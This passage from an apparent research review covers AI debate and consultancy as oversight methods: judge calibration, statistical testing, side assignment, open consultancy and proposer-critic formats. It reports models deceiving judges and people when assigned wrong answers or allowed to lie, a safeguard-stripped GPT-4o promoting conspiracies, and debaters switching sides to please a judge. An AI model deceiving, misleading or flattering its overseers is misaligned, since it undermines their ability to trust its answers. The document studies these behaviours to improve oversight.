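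This score is called pointwise mutual information. *MITS* (2025) uses it to score chains of reasoning, so as to penalise text that would be likely whatever the question. *PromptNCE* (2026) tries to estimate it from probabilities that a model writes in its replies, which would make it usable with closed models.

Full subtraction can overcorrect, because a model given a clear question may rely less on familiar wording. Kumar therefore multiplies the second term by a factor g between 0 and 1. g is close to 1 when the question barely changes the model's predictions for the next piece of text, and close to 0 when it changes them completely. In the example, the choice switches to the restricted market once g exceeds one third.

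Kumar tested both versions on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, using 1,838 two-answer questions about everyday physical tasks. In 1,195 cases, the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one even without seeing the question. The uncalibrated model scored 94% on these and 27% on the other 643. Full subtraction changed these scores to 54% and 71%, and overall accuracy fell from 71% to 60%. The scaled version scored 81% and 52%, and overall accuracy stayed at 71% because it gained 161 right answers in the second group and lost 159 in the first.

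Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they subtracted the score without the image from the score with it. On yes-or-no questions, a fixed subtraction raised LLaVA's accuracy by 33 points on images that contradict common sense and lowered it by 14 on ordinary ones. When they varied the strength by question and changed an answer only if the evidence for the change was strong, accuracy rose by 24 points on the first kind of image and fell by 5 on the second. Subtraction does not distinguish a preference from knowledge, since both make an answer likely in advance. Calibrating a debate judge is therefore more useful for flagging questions on which the wording may drive the prior answer than for replacing that answer.

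### Sorting the questions by the prior answer

A blind judge may score 70 out of 100 because it knows the answers or because it prefers answers that happen to be correct. Telling these apart requires questions on which the preferred answer is sometimes wrong. Chen and colleagues used matched pairs of images with the same question and options but different correct answers. Qwen3-VL-32B was right on 96.5% of the ordinary images, which alone would suggest that it reads images almost perfectly, but on only 66.5% of the unusual ones.

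The experimenter sorts the questions by whether the judge's prior answer was right. A judge that was already right can give a correct verdict while ignoring every argument, so only the questions it first got wrong show whether debate can overcome a mistaken leaning. These may be scarce, since several recent judge models start above 80% accuracy. The other questions still matter, because the judge can also abandon a correct answer during a debate.

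Suppose the judge first gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong. After the debate, it corrects 9 of its wrong answers and abandons 7 of its right ones.

| | Right after the debate | Wrong after the debate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong before | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The judge corrects 30% of its wrong answers but abandons 10% of its right ones, so its accuracy rises only from 70% to 72%. A judge that corrected two answers and abandoned none would show the same rise, although the debate would have affected it far less. Carro and colleagues found similar shifts in opposite directions behind nearly flat averages.

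The net figure also depends on how many answers the judge had right before the debate. With the same two rates, a judge that began with 50 right answers would gain 10, and one that began with 90 would lose 6. Comparing net gains between judges can therefore make a debate format look good or bad just because the judges had different prior answers.

### Testing the change

McNemar's test checks whether corrections outnumber losses by more than chance would explain. It excludes the 84 questions on which the judge was right both times or wrong both times. If the debate had no overall tendency to help or harm, each of the 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 9 to 7 would then occur about 80% of the time (p = 0.80), so the result is no evidence of a net improvement. The split would have to be at least 13 to 3 for p to fall below 0.05.

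This is the exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models on Yiddish. A common approximation, given in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here it gives (2 − 1)²/16 = 0.0625, which also corresponds to a p of about 0.80 on the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The number of changes matters as well as the difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a case with 8 corrections and 1 loss, for which the exact test gives p = 0.04 even though the sample has only 20 items.

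Debates can change many of the judge's verdicts and still produce a high p-value. With 30 corrections and 30 losses, p would be 1 even though the judge changed 60 verdicts. The experimenter should therefore report both counts alongside the test. The test also assumes that the questions are independent. Two versions of one debate with the speaking order reversed are not independent, so the experimenter should count them as one question or group them in the analysis.

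Some changes would happen without any debate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models answered 433 questions in two languages. Each model was right in one language and wrong in the other on between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions, with roughly equal numbers in each direction. The 16 changes in the example fall within that range. The experimenter can find out how many the arguments caused by asking the blind judge again in different words and counting its corrections and losses in the same way. If the judge also corrects 9 of its 30 wrong answers without a debate, those corrections are not evidence that the debate had an effect.

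## Measuring the debaters' preferences and their effect on persuasion

An experimenter can record a debater's prior answer by asking it the question before assigning a side, and then check whether it wins more often when it defends that answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did this with moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. These questions have no official correct answer, so a debater's advantage cannot come simply from defending the answer marked as true.

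### Recording what a debater believes

Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions: 200 moral scenarios with two possible actions, 50 dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered every question five times, in at most 50 words and with an instruction not to stay neutral. The researchers took each model's most common answer to a question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145.

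The models almost always gave the same answer when these questions were repeated. The researchers asked each question six times and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all the answers agree and about 1.10 when they split evenly among the two sides and refusal. GPT-4o averaged 0.0124, the same as if one of the six answers had differed on four questions and all six had agreed on the other 141.

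"Belief" here means an answer that survives repetition and rewording. A trained habit of caution would also produce such answers, and the researchers call their method relatively weak. The filter also favours easy questions, because it removed any question on which even one model hesitated. The remaining questions include whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have, and whether to joke about a stranger's height to amuse friends. Most people would find one side of each easier to defend.

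### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Before each consultancy and each debate in which the models took turns, one model chose which side to defend. The prompt described a judge the researchers had designed to disagree with it. In one example, the model put duty above revenge, so the prompt described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

All four models often switched from their prior answer to the side the judge described in the prompt would like, but they rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge (McNemar's test, p < 0.0001 in both debate and consultancy). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

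The model's goal in the prompt was to convince the judge, so a switch does not necessarily mean that its belief had changed. But a debater that chooses its answer can do better by following the judge's leaning, and these models did so without any training on debates. The judge described to them was fictional, and the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never saw the description and had instructions to be objective.

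This affects the rest of the study because the published prompts repeat the description of the judge when they ask for arguments. A model would therefore face a hostile judge when defending its prior answer and a friendly one when opposing it. If models work harder to persuade a hostile judge, they will argue better for their prior answers for a reason unrelated to belief.

The other problem is that the model that chose a side spoke first, and its opponent took the remaining side. If two models shared a prior answer and each chose to argue against it, the second speaker defended that answer both times. Some of the advantage the study attributes to speaking second could therefore come from having the easier side. Simultaneous debates avoid this problem because each pair of models argued both sides and the judge read every debate in both orders.

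### Winning with the preferred side

The simultaneous debates gave the judge 24 verdicts on each question. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, a measure of skill borrowed from chess. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A rating difference is the log-odds of winning in different units. A lead of 100 points is a log-odds of 0.58, or a 64% chance of winning. The overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini.

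The researchers then rated each model as if it were two players, one defending its prior answer and one opposing it. All four models had a higher rating when defending their prior answer. In the debates with turns, the gap was small for o3 and Gemini and large for GPT-4o. Claude's rating was close to o3's when both defended their prior answers, but lower overall because Claude was much less persuasive when opposing its prior answer. Consultants also won more often when arguing for their preferred side, whether they had chosen it or the experimenter had assigned it.

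Having every model argue both sides allows a fair comparison of o3 with Gemini, but not of preferred with opposed sides, because all the models may prefer the side that is easier to defend. The study groups the questions by the moral rule that "the LLMs" put first, which suggests that the four models mostly agreed. If they all think a trainer should not lie about certifications, the debater defending its belief always has the easy case, and the judge probably agrees with it. The study's significance tests compare the models with one another, so they do not establish how reliable the gap between preferred and opposed sides is.

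### Better arguments that lose

The researchers also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments without telling it the writer model's prior answer. In each pair, one model had argued both for and against its prior answer to the same question. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the prior answer as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). These arguments also attacked the opponent somewhat more. The models thus seemed to write better arguments against their prior answers, even though they won less often when arguing that side.

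Carro and colleagues suggest an explanation from human psychology, though they doubt that it carries over to AI systems. Lying takes mental effort and often leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which a reader may take for quality. However, the debaters had a word limit, which left little room for longer stories. The explanation also doesn't account for the losses, because if extra elaboration makes an argument look better, it should help in the debate as well.

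A judge that shares the debaters' preference would explain both results. In the model L = b + w, suppose the judge gives the preferred answer an 80% probability before the debate (log-odds of 1.39), and the arguments against it are better by 0.5 in log-odds. The log-odds then fall to 0.89, and the preferred answer still wins 71% of the time. A clear and well-documented case for inventing certifications can lose because the judge rates the practice as wrong. GPT-5-chat had to pick the clearer argument, which it could do without agreeing with it.

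Unfamiliar arguments may also make a better impression. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. In their first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5 and those against it at 3.84, and said they found more new information in the arguments for it. Yet the two sides changed beliefs by similar amounts. Ratings of an argument are therefore a poor substitute for verdicts for measuring how persuasive a debater is.

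### A judge that keeps choosing the same side

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured the same side of a question whoever argued for it. The study measures this as the share of verdicts that went to the more successful side. That share cannot fall below 50%, and even a judge that chose at random would average more than 50%, because a small number of random verdicts rarely splits evenly. The last column of the table gives the average for random choice.

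| Format | Verdicts per question | Average agreement | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate with turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The judge scored 77.7% in consultancy. Four of the eight consultants argued for each side, so a judge that believed every consultant would have scored exactly 50%. The judge must therefore often have rejected a consultant's side even though nobody argued for the other.

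Carro and colleagues attribute the result to the judge's prior beliefs, but one side may have had the better case. An experimenter could test this by giving the same transcripts to several judge models that gave different answers before seeing them. If each judge sides with its own earlier answer, prior beliefs decide the verdict, but if they all choose the same side, the arguments probably do.

Another approach is to change the arguments while keeping the same judge. Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Bias in the Mirror*, asked models how far they agreed with statements on politics and morality, from −10 to 10. Two copies of each model then argued for and against each statement over four turns, and a third copy read the debate and rated the statement again. In a second version, the copy defending the model's original opinion was told to argue badly and stammer.

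Across 14 combinations of model and language, the average rating changed by 0.28 to 8.82 points after a fair debate. Ratings from Qwen models changed least, and those from Mistral and Llama models changed more. Fair debates often strengthened a moderate opinion. This could be because models argue better for what they believe, or because of the reader's own leaning, since the reader was a copy of the debaters and shared their opinion.

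Rennard and colleagues take a small shift as a sign of a deep bias, but after a fair debate it may mean only that the two copies argued equally well. The sabotaged debates are the better test because their arguments clearly favour the side opposite the model's own. The model moved further in sabotaged debates than in fair ones in 9 of the 14 combinations, and less in the other 5. Part of this pattern is probably noise, since each question had five debates and rewording alone moved some ratings by as much as 2.19 points. The twenty people who read GPT-4's debates mostly shifted less than the models did, and none moved by as much as one point on abortion rights.

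### Correct answers and debaters that give up

When a question has a correct answer, a debater usually believes that answer. Khan and colleagues let their debaters read the story behind each question. A model judge that could also read the story chose correctly 92.5% of the time, so the debater arguing for the wrong answer usually had reason to know it was wrong. When that debater loses, it may be because the answer is wrong or because the debater doesn't believe it.

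The same researchers compared 20 debaters built from four models. For some debaters, the model wrote up to 32 candidate arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive, while for others a critic suggested improvements. Every debater had a higher Elo rating when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and the gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasion helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell.

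Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF leaves models bad at defending wrong answers, and that selection picks out the deceptive arguments these models rarely write. This fits the consultancy results, but it doesn't explain why the correct side's advantage grew in debate, where selection gave the same opportunity to deceive. The advantage could have grown because an opponent in a debate can expose false claims.

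The rules also favoured the truth. Debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. The judge's accuracy fell when debaters had to argue without quotations, because those with the wrong answer could lie more easily. Accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, similarly criticises earlier debate and consultancy experiments for giving the truth strict advantages.

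The judges had little basis for preferring one answer beforehand, since the stories were obscure science fiction. When Khan and colleagues examined the debates that human judges got wrong, they blamed poor quotations by the debater defending the correct answer in 67% of cases and the judge's mistaken intuition or prior belief in only 5%. The 5% figure could be much larger in debates about familiar subjects.

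Some debaters lost because they conceded or admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, even when the prompt told them not to. This was common on school and university test questions, where it is hard to write a plausible proof of a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues attributed this behavior to honesty training. They chose stories for their debates partly because a long text contains something to quote for either side, and they used the most tempting wrong answer to each question.

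Concessions make debate look more reliable than it is. When the researchers told a debater that its answer was incorrect and gave it tips on deception, the judge's accuracy rose, usually because the debater confessed. They point out that if the wrong side always concedes, the judge scores 100%, but the method is useless when the model does not know the answer.

It also fails when the model is mistaken. A debater can concede only what it believes to be false, so if it believes the wrong answer, it will concede the correct one. Kenton and colleagues' debater chose the wrong answer on 16% of text questions without a source passage. Suppose two copies of it debated, each conceded whenever it disbelieved its side, and the judge followed the concessions. The judge would be right 84% of the time, the same accuracy as asking the debater directly. If the blind judge scored 60%, the debate would seem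 to add 24 points, even though the arguments had contributed nothing.

Khan and colleagues recommend optimizing debaters for their win rate over both sides of each question, instead of for the judge's accuracy, so that a debater that concedes when assigned a wrong answer scores badly. They also had the model restate its assigned answer before arguing, and gave both sides the same prompt. Experimenters should still count concessions after every change to the prompt, because rewording a small part of the consultant prompt caused concessions on a further 3% of questions.

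### Truth, belief or training to be honest

The truth advantage could have three sources. A correct answer may have better evidence, a debater may argue better for what it believes, or honesty training may make a model less persuasive when it has to argue for an answer it thinks is false. Persuasion studies help separate the effects of truth from those of honesty training, although the speaker in them usually has no opponent.

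In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had a language model argue for an assigned answer in a chat of up to five minutes. Arguing for the correct answer made the model more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. When participants never learned whether the advice had been right, an always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and an always-right one 38%.

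Costello and colleagues varied whether GPT-4o was allowed to lie when arguing for or against conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, a version that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theories and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against them. The ordinary GPT-4o, with a prompt that allowed lying, raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its usual training gave the truth no clear advantage. When the prompt instead required accurate claims, the model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

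The conspiracy theories were overwhelmingly false in all three experiments, so falsity alone did not make them hard to argue for. Having to argue without false claims weakened the case for them. A small effect remained even then, which a model can achieve by choosing true facts selectively. Models also differ in how far training restrains them. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies. But in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developer emphasises safety, lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when its task was to mislead them, and DeepSeek v3 lowered it by 17.5.

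These studies weaken the idea that models are simply bad at defending falsehoods. They don't refute the premise of debate, that an opponent can expose a lie, because a lone persuader faces no opponent. When the correct side wins a debate, experimenters should therefore check whether the debaters were free to lie, and whether the opponent or a quotation check caught them when they did.

### An experiment to separate them

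An experimenter can isolate the effect of belief by using questions on which two models disagree. Suppose model M thinks the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flight, and model N thinks it concentrated on exploratory research. Each model argues for both answers against the same opponent and before the same judge. The table shows invented win rates over many such questions.

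| | Argues for the correct answer | Argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| M, which believes the correct answer | 70% | 40% |
| N, which believes the wrong answer | 56% | 42% |

M does 14 points better than N when defending the correct answer and 2 points worse when defending the wrong one. The average of these differences, 6 points, is M's greater skill. Half the distance between them, 8 points, is the effect of defending an answer the model believes. The judge's leaning and the ease of defending each answer don't affect these results, because they were the same for both models. The calculation assumes that M's advantage in skill is the same for both answers. To check this, the experimenter can add questions on which N, rather than M, believes the correct answer.

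The correct answer also won more often than the wrong one, by 63% to 41% on average. That gap still includes the effect of the judge's leaning. The experimenter can remove this effect by using two groups of questions of equal size, one where the blind judge favours the correct answer and one where it favours the wrong answer just as strongly. The remaining difference is the truth advantage. Repeating the debates without an opponent or without verified quotations would show how much of that advantage depends on the rules.

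To test whether honesty training explains the 8-point effect, the experimenter would repeat the experiment with versions of M and N tuned only to be helpful, as Kenton and colleagues proposed for their own study. If the effect disappears, the original models were probably holding back when they argued against their beliefs. If it remains, the models may be able to produce more arguments for what they believe. In both runs, the experimenter would also need to count debates that end in a concession separately, since a few of them could produce the whole effect.

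Such an experiment needs about 300 independent debates in each of the table's four cells to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 8 points at the usual 5% significance level. If M and N disagree on a tenth of all questions, the experimenter must start with about 3,000 questions. The experimenter could instead create a disagreement on any question by giving one copy of a model a document containing a false statement, but that copy might then also lack the facts it needs to argue for the truth.

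## Choosing who argues for which answer

When debaters are assigned sides, each candidate answer has a defender. This is also true in open debate, where one debater picks the answer it would give anyway and the other must oppose it. In a proposer-critic debate, the critic may be allowed to agree with the proposer, and the judge might then never read a case for any other answer.

Suppose a debater wrongly prefers "exploratory research" in the supersonic question. With assigned sides or in open debate, the judge still reads a case for the restricted market. In a proposer-critic debate, the debater may propose research and a critic with the same preference may agree, so the judge reads two endorsements of the wrong answer.

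Assigning sides also creates a problem, since models often argue badly for answers they think are wrong. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that its researchers dropped largely for this reason. People with no programming experience had to pick the correct output of a function, with help from models that argued for the wrong output half the time. The researchers could not get GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus to argue competently enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

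### Nine tasks with assigned sides

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of these formats. Earlier work had mostly used one reading task. On that task, Khan and colleagues found that human judges were right 60% of the time when blind, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not. Another five had no hidden text and covered exam subjects, hard science, maths, logic and common misconceptions. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it also served as a judge, as did three weaker models.

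Debate helped most when the judge lacked the source text. On the five text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate significantly beat direct question answering only when GPT-3.5 judged (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro both did worse after debate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to benefit, and note that Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters had no advantage over it.

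The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made its own logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In 6 of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer exploited this. Assigning sides can therefore produce a correct rebuttal that the judge still fails to use.

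### When the debater chooses

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues reused the same transcripts. They asked the debater model each question directly, then treated the debater that had defended the model's answer as the one that had chosen its side. For open consultancy, they kept only the consultancies in which the consultant had argued for the model's own answer. The model usually chose the correct answer, for example on 84% of text questions without a source.

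In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant equally often whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. In open debate, the judge followed wrong choices much less often than in open consultancy. It also followed correct choices somewhat less often, because the opponent sometimes won while arguing for the wrong answer.

That loss of accuracy matters because correct choices are more common. With 84% correct choices, losing one percentage point of accuracy on them in debate cancels a gain of 5.25 points on the wrong ones. On questions with a source text, the judge was more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did worse in open debate.

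Two formats with the same accuracy can give very different rewards. The example below assumes that 84% of choices are correct and uses invented rates at which the judge accepts the debater's choice.

| | Accepts a correct choice | Accepts a wrong choice | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 85% | 85% | 74% |
| Open debate | 78% | 50% | 74% |

If the reward is the judge's acceptance, a consultant is rewarded as much for a wrong choice as for a correct one, so training gives it no incentive to abandon a mistaken preference. In the debate, a correct choice wins 28 percentage points more often than a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude from their results that training on a weak judge's verdicts is less likely to amplify wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy.

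However, the debaters in these transcripts had assigned sides and did not know that the researchers would later treat one of them as having chosen its side, so the experiment shows how verdicts relate to a model's preference, but not how models would behave if they could choose. Consultants with wrong answers were also more convincing when the answer was their own than when the experimenter had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the model makes mistakes on harder questions. Alternatively, the judge may have shared some of those mistakes and needed little persuasion.

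### The case for open consultancy

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to argue for, as a stronger baseline for debate research, and Kenton and colleagues adopted this method. In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes it scores only 50%. If the consultant chooses its answer and is right 84% of the time, the same judge scores 84%. A debate format that beats only ordinary consultancy may therefore do so because of how that baseline assigns answers.

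Roger argues more broadly that letting the consultant choose which answer to defend can work even if it would like to mislead people. Training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge, so it learns to pick the answer it can defend more convincingly. A well-trained consultant therefore picks the correct answer when its best case for that answer is stronger than its best case for the wrong one, whatever it would prefer to say. The user can then take its choice as the answer without consulting the judge.

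These strengths include the judge's own leaning, which can make the wrong answer more convincing than the right one. If c₂ is greater than c₁, open consultancy reliably produces the wrong answer, while random assignment is right half the time. Roger replies that someone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

Free choice also helps on questions that need a long calculation. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to work through the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support its opponent. A consultant that can choose its answer can do the calculation first and then defend the result.

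A commenter on the post objected that an argument's strength depends on the format. A judge who is not an expert might accept a proof that √3 is rational and, separately, a proof that it is irrational. A judge who reads both together can accept only one, and each side can attack the other's proof. Roger agreed that debate will probably work better with very capable AIs, but considered it an open empirical question when and on which tasks this begins to matter. He had estimated a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat debate on Khan and colleagues' reading task. The results on questions with a source text agree with this estimate, but the consultants in those experiments had no such training.

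The judge must also avoid learning how often the consultant is right. A judge that has learned that the consultant chooses correctly 84% of the time has good reason to accept every argument, and the consultant's reward then no longer depends on which answer it chooses. Roger therefore advises the judge to score each argument as if the consultant had been assigned a side at random.

### When both debaters choose

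Elasky and Nakasako (2026) let both debaters write their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles. The judge could accept both solutions, one or neither. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in one.

The largest loss came on programming tasks where both solutions were wrong. On these, the judge, GPT-5-nano, gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancies with the same number of models. Elasky and Nakasako suggested that when two confident opponents answer each other's objections, the judge thinks one of them must be right. But their later work traced the rise in wrongly accepted programs to vague instructions and faulty tests in the benchmark. These had marked some valid programs as wrong, so the 11% is a poor estimate of how easily the judge was fooled. The format still lets both debaters pick the same wrong answer,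 which assigning sides would prevent.

### A critic that may agree

With a third researcher, Naman Goyal, they then tested proposer-critic debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The proposer writes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, acting as critic, reads it and decides whether to agree. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge rules on the solution. The paper compares this format with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution alone. Neither format requires a model to defend an answer it rejects.

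The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. They tried five pairs of models, each with a judge that came from the same model family as the debaters but was weaker at solving the problems.

Their main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and wrong proposals. For correct proposals, the F1 score is

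F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of correct proposals the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts and c the number of correct ones it rejects. The F1 score for wrong proposals uses the same formula, with a as the number of wrong proposals it rejects and the two kinds of error as b and c. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

Accuracy alone may not show that a judge always gives the same verdict. Suppose 75 of 100 proposals are correct. One judge accepts all of them and is 75% accurate. Another accepts 60 of the correct proposals and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so it is also 75% accurate.

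| | Accepts everything | Distinguishes between proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| F1, correct proposals | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1, wrong proposals | 0 | 0.55 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.43 | 0.69 |

A judge that rewards every proposal would be useless for training. This matters when comparing formats, because a consultant's one-sided defence makes judges more likely to accept its answer.

The next table shows the difference between debate and open consultancy, in percentage points, under the main prompts. The accuracy figures come from a later update, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

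| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +0.6 |

The first three gains are statistically significant on both measures. The changes in the last two rows are not, though the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points in macro-F1. In the three pairs that gained, wrongful acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same.

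Differences in how often the judge says yes explain little of debate's 14-point gain in macro-F1 for the larger Qwen pair on code. Elasky and colleagues checked this after a commenter worried that macro-F1 favours debate because it penalises a judge that says yes more often, even if both judges are guessing. The judge accepted 79.0% of proposals after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that guessed at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point.

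The critic's first statement also countered the leanings judges showed when they read only the proposal. The share of wrong proposals accepted fell by 35.0 percentage points for Qwen and 20.5 for Gemini, both lenient judges. The stricter Opus 4.5 accepted 33.3 points more of the correct proposals, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. A good critic can thus counter a judge's leaning for or against the proposer, but the experiment did not test leanings toward the content of a particular answer.

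Speeches after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the three pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first statement. In preliminary tests with both Qwen pairs on code, adding a second consultant with its own solution did not make consultancy work as well as debate. The benefit of debate therefore seems to come from one independent check of the answer.

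### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling correct proposals from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge. The researchers also tested this condition by changing the judge of the larger Qwen debates on code. With Qwen3.5-122B judging instead of the 35B model, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

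Prompts had a similar effect. The main prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a concrete failure before rejecting a program. Some judges responded by inventing failures. Removing these instructions improved the 35B judge's verdicts after consultancy and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which the paper treats as the more dependable estimate. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, although part of the drop came from verdicts that couldn't be read because of how they were laid out.

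To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts. Judges in the three pairs that gained worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair and format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised what the critic had said.

The update expresses less confidence about this second condition and says that even the current judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic tends to make mistakes on harder problems, which could explain some of the drop. But a judge can also write out a check and still reach the critic's conclusion, so frequent checking does not prove that the judge would catch the critic's errors.

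Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions, because the three pairs that gained met both and the other two met neither. Both pairs tested on logic gained, so the difficulty of the puzzles may also have contributed. The judge always read the critic after the proposer, so position bias could have affected the results. Elasky and colleagues later added maths problems and reported gains in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One was gpt-oss on maths, where macro-F1 rose from 0.682 after consultancy to 0.746 after debate. However, the same judge scored 0.750 when it read only the proposed solution, so debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence but did not improve on having no defence.

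For answer preferences, the main weakness is that the critic and the proposer are the same model. On code and logic, these models are better at checking solutions than finding them. They solve 60% to 74% of problems but judge 76% to 91% of proposals correctly. A critic can catch a faulty program by working through a test input, but it has no comparable way to catch a false assumption it shares with the proposer. If the model assumes supersonic airliners never flew, it will probably accept that mistake as critic too. When critics in the study erred, they mostly accepted wrong solutions. Critics from other model families might notice different errors, but these experiments only paired models from one family.

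### A choice of format for 200 questions

Suppose an experimenter has 200 two-answer questions about technology policy, like the supersonic one. The debater model gets 160 right when asked directly. The blind judge gets 120 right, and the experimenter wants to know whether debate can correct the judge's 80 wrong answers.

In a proposer-critic debate, the proposer would answer 40 of the 200 questions incorrectly. If a critic of the same model agreed with 30 of those answers, the judge would read no case for the correct answer on those questions, many of which would probably be among the 80 where the judge needs help. The experimenter therefore assigns the sides, so that a debater defends the correct answer on all 200 questions.

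The experimenter can also use the same debates to estimate the result of letting the debater choose which answer to defend. This means counting how often the judge sided with the debater's 160 right direct answers and how often with its 40 wrong ones, as Kenton and colleagues did. Running two consultancies per question, one for each answer, provides both baselines. All 400 give the baseline for ordinary consultancy, and the 200 in which the consultant argued for its own answer give the baseline for open consultancy. If the questions had no second candidate answer, as with programs or written plans, a proposer-critic debate would be more practical. The experimenter would then first check on a sample that the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does alone.

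The debaters should write their turns simultaneously. When they alternate, the second debater can answer an argument that the first has no chance to defend, and Carro and colleagues found a bias towards the second debater in this format. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between simultaneous and alternating turns. But this bias may not show up in average accuracy, because it raises accuracy when the debater with the correct answer speaks second and lowers it when that debater speaks first.

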